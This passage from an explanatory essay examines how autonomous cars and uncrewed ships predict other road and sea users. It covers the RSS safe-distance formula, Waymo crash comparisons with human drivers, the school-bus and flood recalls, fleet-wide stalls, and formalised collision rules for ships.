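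Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, about the speed of the car in Tempe. The response takes 0.5 seconds, with acceleration of up to 3 m/s². The rear car brakes by at least 4 m/s² and the front car by at most 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.375 + 21.5²/8 − 20²/16 = 10.375 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43.2 metres.

If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² or more, its braking distance falls from 57.8 to 38.5 metres and the safe distance to 23.9 metres. At 20 m/s, this shortens the gap from 2.2 to 1.2 seconds. The difference matters in dense traffic, where other drivers will move into a large gap and force the rear car to drop back again.

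When the gap falls below d, the rear car has to respond as the formula assumes and brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if the rear car always does this, it never hits the one in front, provided that the front car stays within its braking limit and does not reverse. If the gap is safe to begin with, it must become unsafe before the cars can collide, and each time it does, the required response begins early enough to prevent a collision.

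*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, the proof checker Jeannin and colleagues used for ACAS X, to confirm the result for movement along the lane.

### Who decides what is foreseeable

RSS uses a limit on how hard the driver ahead could reasonably brake, rather than a prediction of what that driver will probably do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that the car behind cannot know this limit. A limit that is too low does not account for real emergencies. If the limit is infinite, the car must assume the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, and the safe distance in the two examples rises to 68.2 and 48.9 metres. They argue that driving this defensively would block traffic and confuse other drivers, so they want regulators to set reasonable values.

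IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, such as how hard they may brake or accelerate, but it does not set the values. Developers who choose their own values have a commercial reason to assume milder behaviour, because their cars can then follow more closely and brake less often. A regulator has no such interest and could set the same values for every developer, but suitable values vary with the road, the weather and local habits. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the RSS model permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, but that the boundary between them depends on what a particular society accepts.

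Engineers could base the limit on measurements, for example by recording thousands of emergency stops and choosing a value that only one driver in 10,000 exceeds. That would again be a statistical forecast, and someone would still have to decide whether one in 10,000 is acceptable. One advantage of the limit over a learned forecast is that it is a single published number that a court or regulator can examine.

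When a driver exceeds the limit, the guarantee no longer applies, although a collision does not always follow. In the second example, where the gap is 23.9 metres, a front car that brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 stops 5 metres sooner. The rear car then hits it at about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h) if it accelerated throughout its response time, but stops with about half a metre to spare if it kept its speed until it braked. Worst-case assumptions about one car can make up for assumptions about the other that were too mild, but they can't be relied on to do so.

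Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such accidents will happen. They promise only that an RSS car will never cause a collision, and they add that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules. Critics can reply that most road users are people who have not agreed to such rules, and that an injured person gains little from proof that the car was not to blame. The defence is that every driver already relies on similar assumptions, since nobody could use a busy road while preparing for the worst that every other driver might physically do.

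The crash in Tempe is a hard case for this approach. An RSS check that relied on Uber's classification would have treated Herzberg as a stationary object, or as a vehicle keeping to the next lane, and would not have responded until it was too late. The limits on behaviour also depend on the class, because a pedestrian can turn sideways into a lane much faster than a car can. Even with the right class, the engineers would have had to decide whether someone might cross there. Herzberg was breaking Arizona law by doing so, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, but the NTSB concluded that anyone testing a car in a city should anticipate people crossing mid-block.

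## Robotaxi fleets in city traffic

If a fleet of self-driving cars drives far enough, its crash record eventually shows how well the cars predict what the people around them will do. Uber's test cars never drove that far, but by the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. An analyst can use that record to estimate fairly closely how often the cars will crash next month on the same streets. The record is much less useful for predicting what one car will do beside a school bus, or whether hundreds of cars will stop at once.

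### Two comparisons with human drivers

The more independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Its paper *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas and years, leaving out motorways. The two kinds of record are hard to compare because robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, including a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of them.

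That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The interval accounts for chance but not for misjudgements by the three readers, who often had only vague or partly redacted descriptions. The study is a preprint, and its mileage figures come from Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies do not volunteer such figures, so outsiders cannot work out how often their cars crash.

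Waymo's own comparison covers all 271.3 million miles and uses outcomes that are harder to miscount. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated. That works out to about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers, and about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024. If the figure of 58 is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes is 85% to 99%. Waymo's researchers described the method in an earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025).

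The two studies agree closely on injury crashes, at 81% and 82%, but they start from different estimates of how people drive. These are the injury crashes per million miles:

| City | Human drivers, Teoh and colleagues | Human drivers, Waymo | Waymo cars, Teoh and colleagues | Waymo cars, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
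| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 0.86 |

Waymo raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without that correction, the human rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles fall to 1.33 and 1.69, almost exactly the IIHS values. In San Francisco the rate falls only to 4.56, still more than three times the IIHS value. Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's method is better suited to estimating what would have happened if people had driven those miles, but it relies on a model of how risk varies within a city. Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than either group of human drivers.

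CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) objects that the human comparison group includes old cars without modern driver aids. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims for its cars than for all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than for human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021. On those figures, the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference. The human group also includes drunk and distracted drivers. As Teoh and colleagues note, a lower crash rate than the average driver's does not show that a robotaxi drives as well as a person could.

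Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures, because a robotaxi between trips has nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes from all operators with a national sample of human ones. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Counting only robotaxis with passengers raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes are down by the same 82%. That is good evidence that the cars have fewer violent crashes, though part of the injury reduction may still come from empty cars.

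Waymo's earlier crash record was also a good forecast of its average for spring 2026, though this was a modest test. CleanTechnica reported the company's figures to the end of March, which showed 82% fewer injury crashes over 220 million miles. Subtracting them from the June totals gives a reduction of about 80% to 86% for the next three months, depending on rounding and assuming that Waymo did not revise its older counts. In the same three months, floodwater in San Antonio swept away a Waymo, a kind of event that could not be foreseen from crash rates.

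### Deaths and the 275-million-mile threshold

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. They put the human rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure bound, about 3/n after n miles without a death, falls to that rate at about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed more than twelve years to cover that distance.

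Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week by mid-2026 and passed 275 million miles in early July. But the upper limit of 3/n applies only to a record without a death. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the 50 million miles to the end of 2024, which is still consistent with a rate of up to 6 per 100 million miles. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was stationary, but the death counts in its record because the human death rate also includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n and the distance needed to about 435 million miles. With two deaths, the distance needed is nearly 580 million miles.

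Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths and says that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its category of serious crashes includes fatal ones and contains about three crashes, so if the category is complete, between one and three were fatal. The upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes is then between 1.7 and 2.9 per 100 million miles. The rate for human drivers on the same kinds of road was about 2.2 in the IIHS data. Waymo is therefore only now reaching the mileage at which its data could show that robotaxis have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Even then, the rate would be an average over every software version since driverless service began, and the next version may have a different rate.

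### Who runs into whom

Rear-end crashes depend more than any other type on whether the driver behind anticipates what the car ahead will do, and Waymo has reduced them least. Its cars had 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, where human drivers would have had 169. These make up almost half of its cars' injury crashes. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had 404.

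In most of these crashes, another vehicle hits the robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues found two cases in which a driverless Waymo ran into the car ahead, 91% fewer per mile than for human drivers (rate ratio 0.09, interval 0.02 to 0.37). Another driver ran into the Waymo in 13 cases, 40% fewer per mile than for human drivers (0.60, interval 0.35 to 1.03), but chance alone could explain that smaller difference. Across all operators, Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, a robotaxi hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind, while for human drivers the two are equally common.

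One possible explanation is that robotaxis brake when following drivers do not expect it. Another is that careful driving mostly prevents crashes into the vehicle in front, because a car can control its distance from that vehicle but has little influence over the driver behind. The figures fit the second explanation better. If robotaxis surprised following drivers more often than human drivers do, other drivers should hit them more often per mile, but the best estimate is that they hit them less often. Jang also checked whether the car was stationary at impact, as were 52% of robotaxis and 65% of human-driven cars in rear-end crashes, and saw no sign that abrupt braking distorted the result. But being stationary at impact does not show whether a car had been waiting at a red light or had stopped a second earlier for no visible reason, which braking data from before the crash could show.

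Hively (2026) mentions in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* that passengers have experienced sudden stops, but does not say how often. Unexpected stops also rarely appear in the crash comparisons. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes involving contact with a Waymo, so it includes a vehicle hitting a stopped Waymo but leaves out two other vehicles colliding while avoiding it, or a street blocked without a collision.

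### School buses

When a US school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, drivers must stop until the signals end, and children rely on that when they cross the road. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around such a bus while students were getting off. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October and predicted that there had very probably been similar incidents, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. In November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), written to Waymo on NHTSA's behalf, reported that Austin's school district had documented 19. In one of them, according to Michigan Public (2025), a student was still in the road.

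In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was holding the bus up, and the car drove on to get out of the bus's way. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

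Each feature made sense separately, and the fault appeared only when they worked together. Testing could have revealed it, because the law is explicit and a stopped school bus is easy to simulate. But the engineers would have had to repeat the test after a change with no obvious connection to school buses, and vary the test enough to include the situations that set the car moving.

Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November 2025. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the Austin district's complaint that five of its 19 cases came after Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November, though some of those cars may not yet have received the update. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had been adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) summarises the filing,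 in which the regulator stated that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo responded that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

The incident rate could have fallen sharply after the correction even if most of the incidents happened after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction, while the later period may have lasted almost a year, with the fleet driving more miles each week. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate either rate. The filing does show that the incidents continued, although Waymo had said in December that it believed its updates would fix the problem.

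### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, an empty Waymo slowed down at a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, then drove in. Salado Creek carried it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the city on 4 April. In Austin, cameras recorded Waymos stalling in a flooded street, and other drivers had to go round them.

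Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because on faster roads their software "may allow the vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water", according to the recall report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026). Anyone following would have taken the slowing as a sign that the car was about to stop. Engineers could have reproduced the situation on a test track, but only if they had thought to combine impassable water with a faster road. Waymo had already recalled 1,212 cars in 2025 after minor crashes with obstacles in the road.

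Waymo first responded by tightening weather restrictions and changing its maps on the day of the accident, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The company had found that its operating envelope was too wide, and these changes narrowed it without making the cars any better at judging water. This can work quickly because predicting where heavy rain may cause flooding is easier than predicting whether a particular car can get through a particular stretch of water. It also reduces service, and Waymo's robotaxis in San Antonio were still off the road in mid-May.

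### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

Geoffrey Fowler found that Waymos often failed to stop for him at the San Francisco crosswalk. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball examined what would happen if driverless cars always stopped. He treated a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side would like to go first but both lose badly if neither gives way. With human drivers, a pedestrian usually waits, because the driver might be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop.

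The argument comes down to one probability. Let b be what a pedestrian gains by crossing at once, L the loss if the car does not stop, and q the chance that it does not. Crossing is better than waiting when

(1 − q) × b > q × L.

Suppose a pedestrian gives saving a few seconds a value of 1 and being hit a value of −10,000. If one driver in 1,000 fails to stop, crossing is worth about 1 − 10 = −9, and the pedestrian waits. If a robotaxi fails to stop once in 100,000 times, crossing is worth about 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the pedestrian steps out. The company cannot deter this by threatening to drive on, because once somebody is in the road, stopping is the best choice for the company too. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could behave with impunity and that robotaxis would be slow in busy districts. He also suggested, as a possible benefit, that the same change could make city neighbourhoods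 more pedestrian-oriented.

Waymo's record gives some support to the premise that robotaxis rarely hit pedestrians: its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93. Crash records cannot be used to tell whether people take advantage of this, because a pedestrian who steps out and makes the car brake leaves no crash to report. The clearest field evidence of exploitation is sabotage. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They had learned how cautiously the cars react and exploited it, but to protest rather than to cross the road sooner. A direct test would count how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same crossings, and repeat the count over several years as residents learn how robotaxis behave.

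### When many cars stop at once

IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock during widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025. In Wuhan, many robotaxis stalled at once in 2026. Nobody could have predicted either event from crash rates, or even from a perfect record of how often each car stalls.

Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and each is stalled 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average 10 are stalled at any moment, and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Traffic managers could plan for 20. A hundred stalled cars would be almost 29 standard deviations above the average, with a probability below 1 in 10⁶⁰. If 100 cars do stall at once, the assumption of independence must be wrong, and the stalls have a common cause.

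Now suppose that each car stalls independently 0.9% of the time, and that for another 0.1% of the time some shared condition stops the whole fleet. Each car is still stalled about 1% of the time, so the average number stalled is still about 10. An inspector who examined the cars one at a time could not tell this fleet from the first, but for roughly nine hours a year all 1,000 cars would be stalled in the street at once.

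Waymo's account of the San Francisco stall shows how such a condition can arise without any car breaking down. The company said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut put out many lights at once, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

A hypothetical example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, each answer takes 30 seconds, and 20 people are on duty. The staff can answer 2,400 requests an hour, far more than the 1,000 they receive, and about 8 cars are waiting at any moment. Then a power cut puts out the traffic lights, and each car needs an answer after every 5 minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 2,400 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer every 25 minutes. It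 spends 20 of those minutes waiting, so about 800 cars are stationary at any moment. To predict this, an analyst needs the number of staff and the number of requests in a power cut, neither of which appears in a car's driving record.

A similar failure occurred during a drone show at the Vivid Sydney festival in 2026. Many of the roughly 1,000 drones suddenly left formation, and almost 90 fell into Darling Harbour, according to ScienceAlert. Nobody was hurt. Reports blamed radio interference, which can affect every drone in an area at once. Even if each drone had a 1% chance of failing during a show, independent failures would bring down about 10, and 90 would be practically impossible.

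Software can also make many cars fail in the same way, because every car in a fleet may run the same release. The release that made Waymos drive past school buses put the fault into 3,067 cars within weeks, although it appeared only when a car met a school bus in certain circumstances. Operators can limit this risk by installing each release on a few cars first, as Waymo did when it spread its school-bus correction over 12 days. Staged releases don't protect against power cuts, floods or mobile network failures, which affect cars whichever release they run. Operators have to test the fleet as a whole for these events, for example by simulating a city with its traffic lights out and counting how many cars wait for help from the same few people.

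## Uncrewed ships and the collision rules written for sailors

A large ship can need several minutes and more than a mile to stop or turn away, so its officers have to predict another ship's movements and act on that prediction long before the two come close. Sailors make these predictions easier by following the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). States agreed the current version in 1972 under what is now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. An officer who knows the rules can usually predict what an unfamiliar ship will do. Software that steers an uncrewed ship has to make the same predictions, and it has to move the ship in ways that officers on other ships can understand.

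### Who gives way and who holds course

For two ships under engine power that can see each other, the rules distinguish three encounters:

- **Overtaking:** a ship that comes up on another from well behind must keep clear of it.
- **Head-on:** both ships turn to starboard (right), so that they pass with their port (left) sides facing each other.
- **Crossing:** the ship that has the other on its starboard side must give way and, if it can, avoid crossing ahead.

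When one ship has to give way, the other is called the stand-on ship and must keep its course and speed. This duty makes the stand-on ship predictable, and the give-way ship relies on that when planning its turn.

The COLREGs give ships a legal duty to make their avoiding manoeuvres easy to notice. Rule 16 requires the give-way ship to take "early and substantial action". Under Rule 8, a change of course or speed should be large enough to be noticed from the other ship by eye or on radar, and a series of small changes should be avoided.

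*Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (Porathe, 2019) describes a collision in the English Channel to which small course changes contributed. The pilot of the bulk carrier Adarte recognised a radar target as the Dunkirk–Dover ferry and assumed that it would cross ahead of him on its usual route, so he applied the crossing rule and gave way with several small turns to starboard. But the ferry's captain was turning to port, because he meant to run south-west outside the shipping lanes and cross them further on. The ships collided, and the ferry sank with the loss of several passengers.

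### A crossing encounter, minute by minute

Suppose ship A is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). Ship B is 8 nautical miles away, 53 degrees to the right of A's bow, and heading west at 16 knots. A has B on its starboard side, so A must give way and B must hold its course.

Both crews need to know the closest point of approach, which is where the distance between the ships will be smallest if neither changes course or speed. If r is B's position relative to A, and w is B's velocity minus A's, the time until that point and the distance at that point are

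t* = −(r · w) / |w|² and d = |r + w t*|.

Measured east and north, r is (6.4, 4.8) miles and w is (−16, −12) knots. Then r · w = −160 and |w|² = 400, so t* is 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. The distance d is zero, which means the ships will collide. An officer can reach the same conclusion with a compass, because B stays on the same bearing as it gets closer. The distance between them shrinks by a mile every three minutes:

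| Minute | Distance | Ship A (give-way) | Ship B (stand-on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 miles | Detects the risk of collision | Detects the risk of collision |
| 6 | 6 miles | Should turn about now | Holds course and speed |
| 15 | 3 miles | Has still not turned | May act, if A is clearly not giving way |
| 21 | 1 mile | Is about to lose its last chance to avoid B alone | Must act from now on |
| 24 | 0 | Collides if neither has acted | Collides if neither has acted |

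If A turns 60 degrees to starboard at minute 6, the ships pass 2.4 miles apart, assuming the turn is instantaneous. The same turn at minute 15 gives only 1.2 miles. A 10-degree turn at minute 6 gives 0.4 miles, and B's officer might not notice the turn. A therefore has to act early and substantially.

Rule 17 allows B to act "as soon as it becomes apparent" that A is not taking appropriate action. It sets no distance, so minute 15 is one officer's plausible judgement. B must act once A can no longer prevent the collision alone, and that moment depends on how A handles. Suppose that A continues straight ahead for two minutes after its officer orders the hardest possible turn, then heads 90 degrees to starboard, and that passing closer than 0.2 miles (370 metres) counts as a collision. The ships will pass at 60% of the distance between them when the turn takes effect, so they must still be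 at least a third of a mile apart at that point. They close by two thirds of a mile during the two-minute delay, so A has to order the turn by the time they are 1 mile apart, at minute 21.

Rule 17 also tells B, if circumstances allow, not to turn to port for a ship on its port side. Suppose B acts at minute 18, when the ships are 2 miles apart, by turning 60 degrees:

| B turns | Passing distance if A carries on | Passing distance if A turns 60° to starboard at the same moment |
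|---|---|---|
| To port | 1.2 miles | 0.4 miles |
| To starboard | 1.5 miles | 1.7 miles |

A turn to port that looks safe becomes dangerous if ship A belatedly takes the action the rules require. Turning to starboard works whether or not A acts. The rule coordinates the two ships much as TCAS coordinates its advice to two aircraft, but without a communication link between them.

### "Early", "substantial" and "in ample time"

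Porathe points out that a programmer needs numbers for these terms and that the COLREGs give none. They also do not define the "ordinary practice of seamen" in Rule 2, which holds crews responsible for any precaution this practice requires. Rule 2 also allows a ship to depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. Porathe remarks that a navigator therefore has to follow the rules but also break them in time, and that after an accident there is a good chance the navigator failed to do one or the other.

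Porathe suggests estimating what counts as early from records of the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which large ships broadcast their positions. Records from a particular area would show how much room navigators keep around their ships there. He also cites a Nautical Institute guideline that ships should try to pass at least 2 miles apart in the open sea and 1 mile apart in restricted waters. By that guideline, A's 60-degree turn is early enough at minute 6 but would be too late at minute 15 in the open sea.

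AIS records would also show where sailors don't follow the rules. An officer on a ferry that crossed between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn at more than 30 knots told Porathe that his ship kept out of everyone's way because it was so fast and manoeuvrable. If the ferry was the stand-on ship, software that relied on the COLREGs would wrongly predict that it would hold its course.

Under Rule 19, when ships cannot see each other in fog, neither is the stand-on ship, and each must act "in ample time" if it detects a risk of collision by radar. Software therefore has to determine whether the ships are in sight of each other before it can tell whether the other one should hold its course. Fog often lies in banks, so an uncrewed ship may be in clear air while the other is hidden. Porathe suggests comparing radar with camera images, since a ship that shows up only on radar is probably in fog. Infrared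 cameras complicate this comparison because they may detect a ship that a sailor could not see.

Porathe wants exact values set in the ships' software rather than fixed distances written into the COLREGs. A text with a number for every situation would be very long and still incomplete, and courts need room to judge each case. Putting the values in software keeps the law flexible, but two manufacturers could choose different values for "early", and neither ship's software would have the other's value.

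### Turning the rules into logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what must happen over time. Its operators include G ("always"), F ("at some point") and U ("until"), and a subscript can limit each one to a period. Hanna Krasowski and Matthias Althoff used it in 2021 to formalise the COLREGs for two engine-driven ships on the open sea. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), which builds on their version, defines each encounter by three conditions: where the other ship is, which way it is heading, and whether a collision is possible. An encounter counts only if it persists for a set time, so a momentary error in the radar data does not trigger a manoeuvre. In simplified form, the crossing rule is

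G( persistent crossing → F_[0, T] sufficient turn ).

The formula requires the give-way ship to make a sufficient turn within time T whenever a crossing encounter has persisted. If an engineer sets T at 5 minutes and the minimum turn at 30 degrees, a program can check any recorded track against the rule. A ship that turned only 10 degrees would fail. Although the formula is exact, the engineer has to choose both values.

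Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, added an order of priority and an emergency rule to the formalised collision rules. They then trained a simulated ship to steer by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Before each choice, a verification step removed every action that would break the formalised rules. In tests on critical encounters, the ship never collided or broke these rules, while ships trained without verification often collided and broke them. The method guarantees compliance only with the formalised rules and only in encounters between two ships.

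In the 2025 paper, a program instead uses the formulas to search for encounters in which the ship breaks a rule, and these become training cases. *Staying on Spec* (2026) uses the formulas to monitor a ship during a voyage. Its monitor considers a set of positions the other vessel could reach, estimated from data, rather than a single forecast path.

Other planners apply the rules when choosing a route. *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance of Unmanned Surface Vehicles in Maritime Environments* (2024) describes a planner that marks out the water a ship may use in each kind of encounter and looks for a path inside it. *A COLREGs-Compliant Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels* (2020) describes one that tracks each nearby vessel separately and assigns it a state, such as "crossing from starboard" or "being overtaken". This planner calculates the closest point of approach by assuming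 that both vessels keep their present velocity. It switches to an emergency state if another vessel does not comply with the COLREGs or a new one appears dangerously close.

### Inferring what another ship intends

Assuming constant velocity would have given a wrong forecast for the Channel ferry, which was turning. A better forecast requires an estimate of what the other crew intends to do. Bayes' rule can provide that estimate from the ship's track, just as it provided beliefs about a robot's goal from the path of its hand.

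Suppose ship B's software knows from local records that 98% of give-way ships eventually turn. Of those that do, 20% have not yet turned when the ships are 3 miles apart, and 2% have not turned at 2 miles. If A is still on its old course at 3 miles, the probability that it will never give way is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.20) ≈ 9%.

At 2 miles, the same calculation gives about 51%, so the forecast can change quickly if A goes a few minutes without turning. The calculation does not settle when A's failure to act has "become apparent", because someone still has to choose the probability at which B should stop holding its course.

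*Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024) describes earlier methods that classify the other vessel as either giving way or standing on. Because the collision rules are ambiguous, this classification can depend on how the programmer interprets them. The paper's method instead infers how the other vessel intends to pass, and when this is unclear, it favours movements that should reveal more about that intention. Such movements could confuse the other crew, and a stand-on ship has little freedom to make them because it must hold its course and speed.

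### When a third ship arrives

The COLREGs define encounters between two ships, so a ship that meets two others at the same time can have contradictory duties. Suppose that while A is meeting B, which is to starboard, a third ship, C, approaches A from port on a collision course. A must turn to give way to B but hold its course for C, and no path satisfies both rules. A sailor would fall back on Rule 2, perhaps turning early enough for C to see the turn and adjust. Software needs a programmer to decide which duty takes priority, and C's crew cannot see what the programmer chose.

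A turn can also create a new encounter. Porathe shows crowded traffic off Skagen, at the northern tip of Denmark, where a vessel that gives way to one ship could come into conflict with another, which might then have to turn as well. A planner that keeps a separate state for each neighbouring ship can detect all of these conflicts and still be unable to predict how one will lead to another.

*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) treats planning among several parties as a game in which each party ranks some of its objectives and leaves others unranked relative to each other. This suits legal duties, because the law does not always set which of two duties comes first. But such a game predicts the behaviour of human crews well only if their priorities resemble those in the model.

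### Trials at sea

The US Navy's best-known uncrewed ship is Sea Hunter, a 40-metre vessel that the company Leidos developed for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In early 2015, before the ship was finished, Leidos reported that a smaller boat with the same kind of software had travelled 35 nautical miles along the Mississippi coast, avoiding land, buoys and other vessels without human direction. By January 2019, Sea Hunter had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back with no crew, except when people from an escort vessel briefly boarded to check its electrical and propulsion systems. The voyage of more than 2,000 nautical miles each way was strong evidence of the ship's endurance, but less so of its ability to avoid collisions, because ships seldom meet in the middle of the Pacific.

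In July 2025, two small naval drone boats collided during a test off California. One had stalled and, while officials tried to fix a software fault, the other ran into its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the test. The rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the two boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed.

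A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical attention.

One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris told Reuters that it stood behind the safety of its product. It remains unclear whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one, predicted its position wrongly or never received a command to stop. If the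 source is right, a proof about the avoidance software alone would not have covered the fault, just as proofs about single ACAS Xu networks did not cover the whole system.

Civilian trials have kept people closer at hand. As part of the MEGURI 2040 project, the Japanese container ship Suzaku sailed about 790 kilometres from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back in early 2022 with a crew aboard. Orca AI, which supplied technology for the trial, reported that the ship made 107 avoidance manoeuvres without human intervention. By the zero-failure bound, 107 manoeuvres without a collision show at best that the collision rate was below about 3% per manoeuvre. A second stage uses four vessels and two remote operations centres, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

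The developers of the Norwegian electric container ship YARA Birkeland planned in 2019 to have it sailing autonomously by 2022, but it entered service that year with a crew aboard. Its route runs through a narrow archipelago busy with gas carriers, leisure boats and kayaks. Porathe reports that traffic controllers in the area asked ships to change their planned route 623 times in 2015. Software steering a ship there therefore also has to handle instructions from shore.

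### The IMO code

In May 2026, the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the first international code for such ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. It covers cargo ships that come under the main safety convention, SOLAS, and have autonomous or remotely operated functions. It excludes warships, so it does not apply to Sea Hunter or the drone boats.

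The code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones. They have to comply with the COLREGs, and their navigation systems must continuously assess the situation and predict how it will develop. Any avoiding action must be timely and must not create another situation with an intolerable risk. The code does not give designers a method for meeting these requirements in the encounter with ships B and C.

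Each ship needs a defined operating envelope that covers its area, traffic conditions, weather limits and any foreseeable loss of equipment. If it leaves the envelope, it must enter a fallback state that its designers have planned and tested. Choosing that state is difficult because a ship that stops its engines still drifts, and other vessels have to avoid it. The provisions on fallback require the ship to be able to notify its own crew and remote operators but do not mention notifying nearby ships. Under the COLREGs, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre because of exceptional circumstances must still show two red lights at night or two black balls by day.

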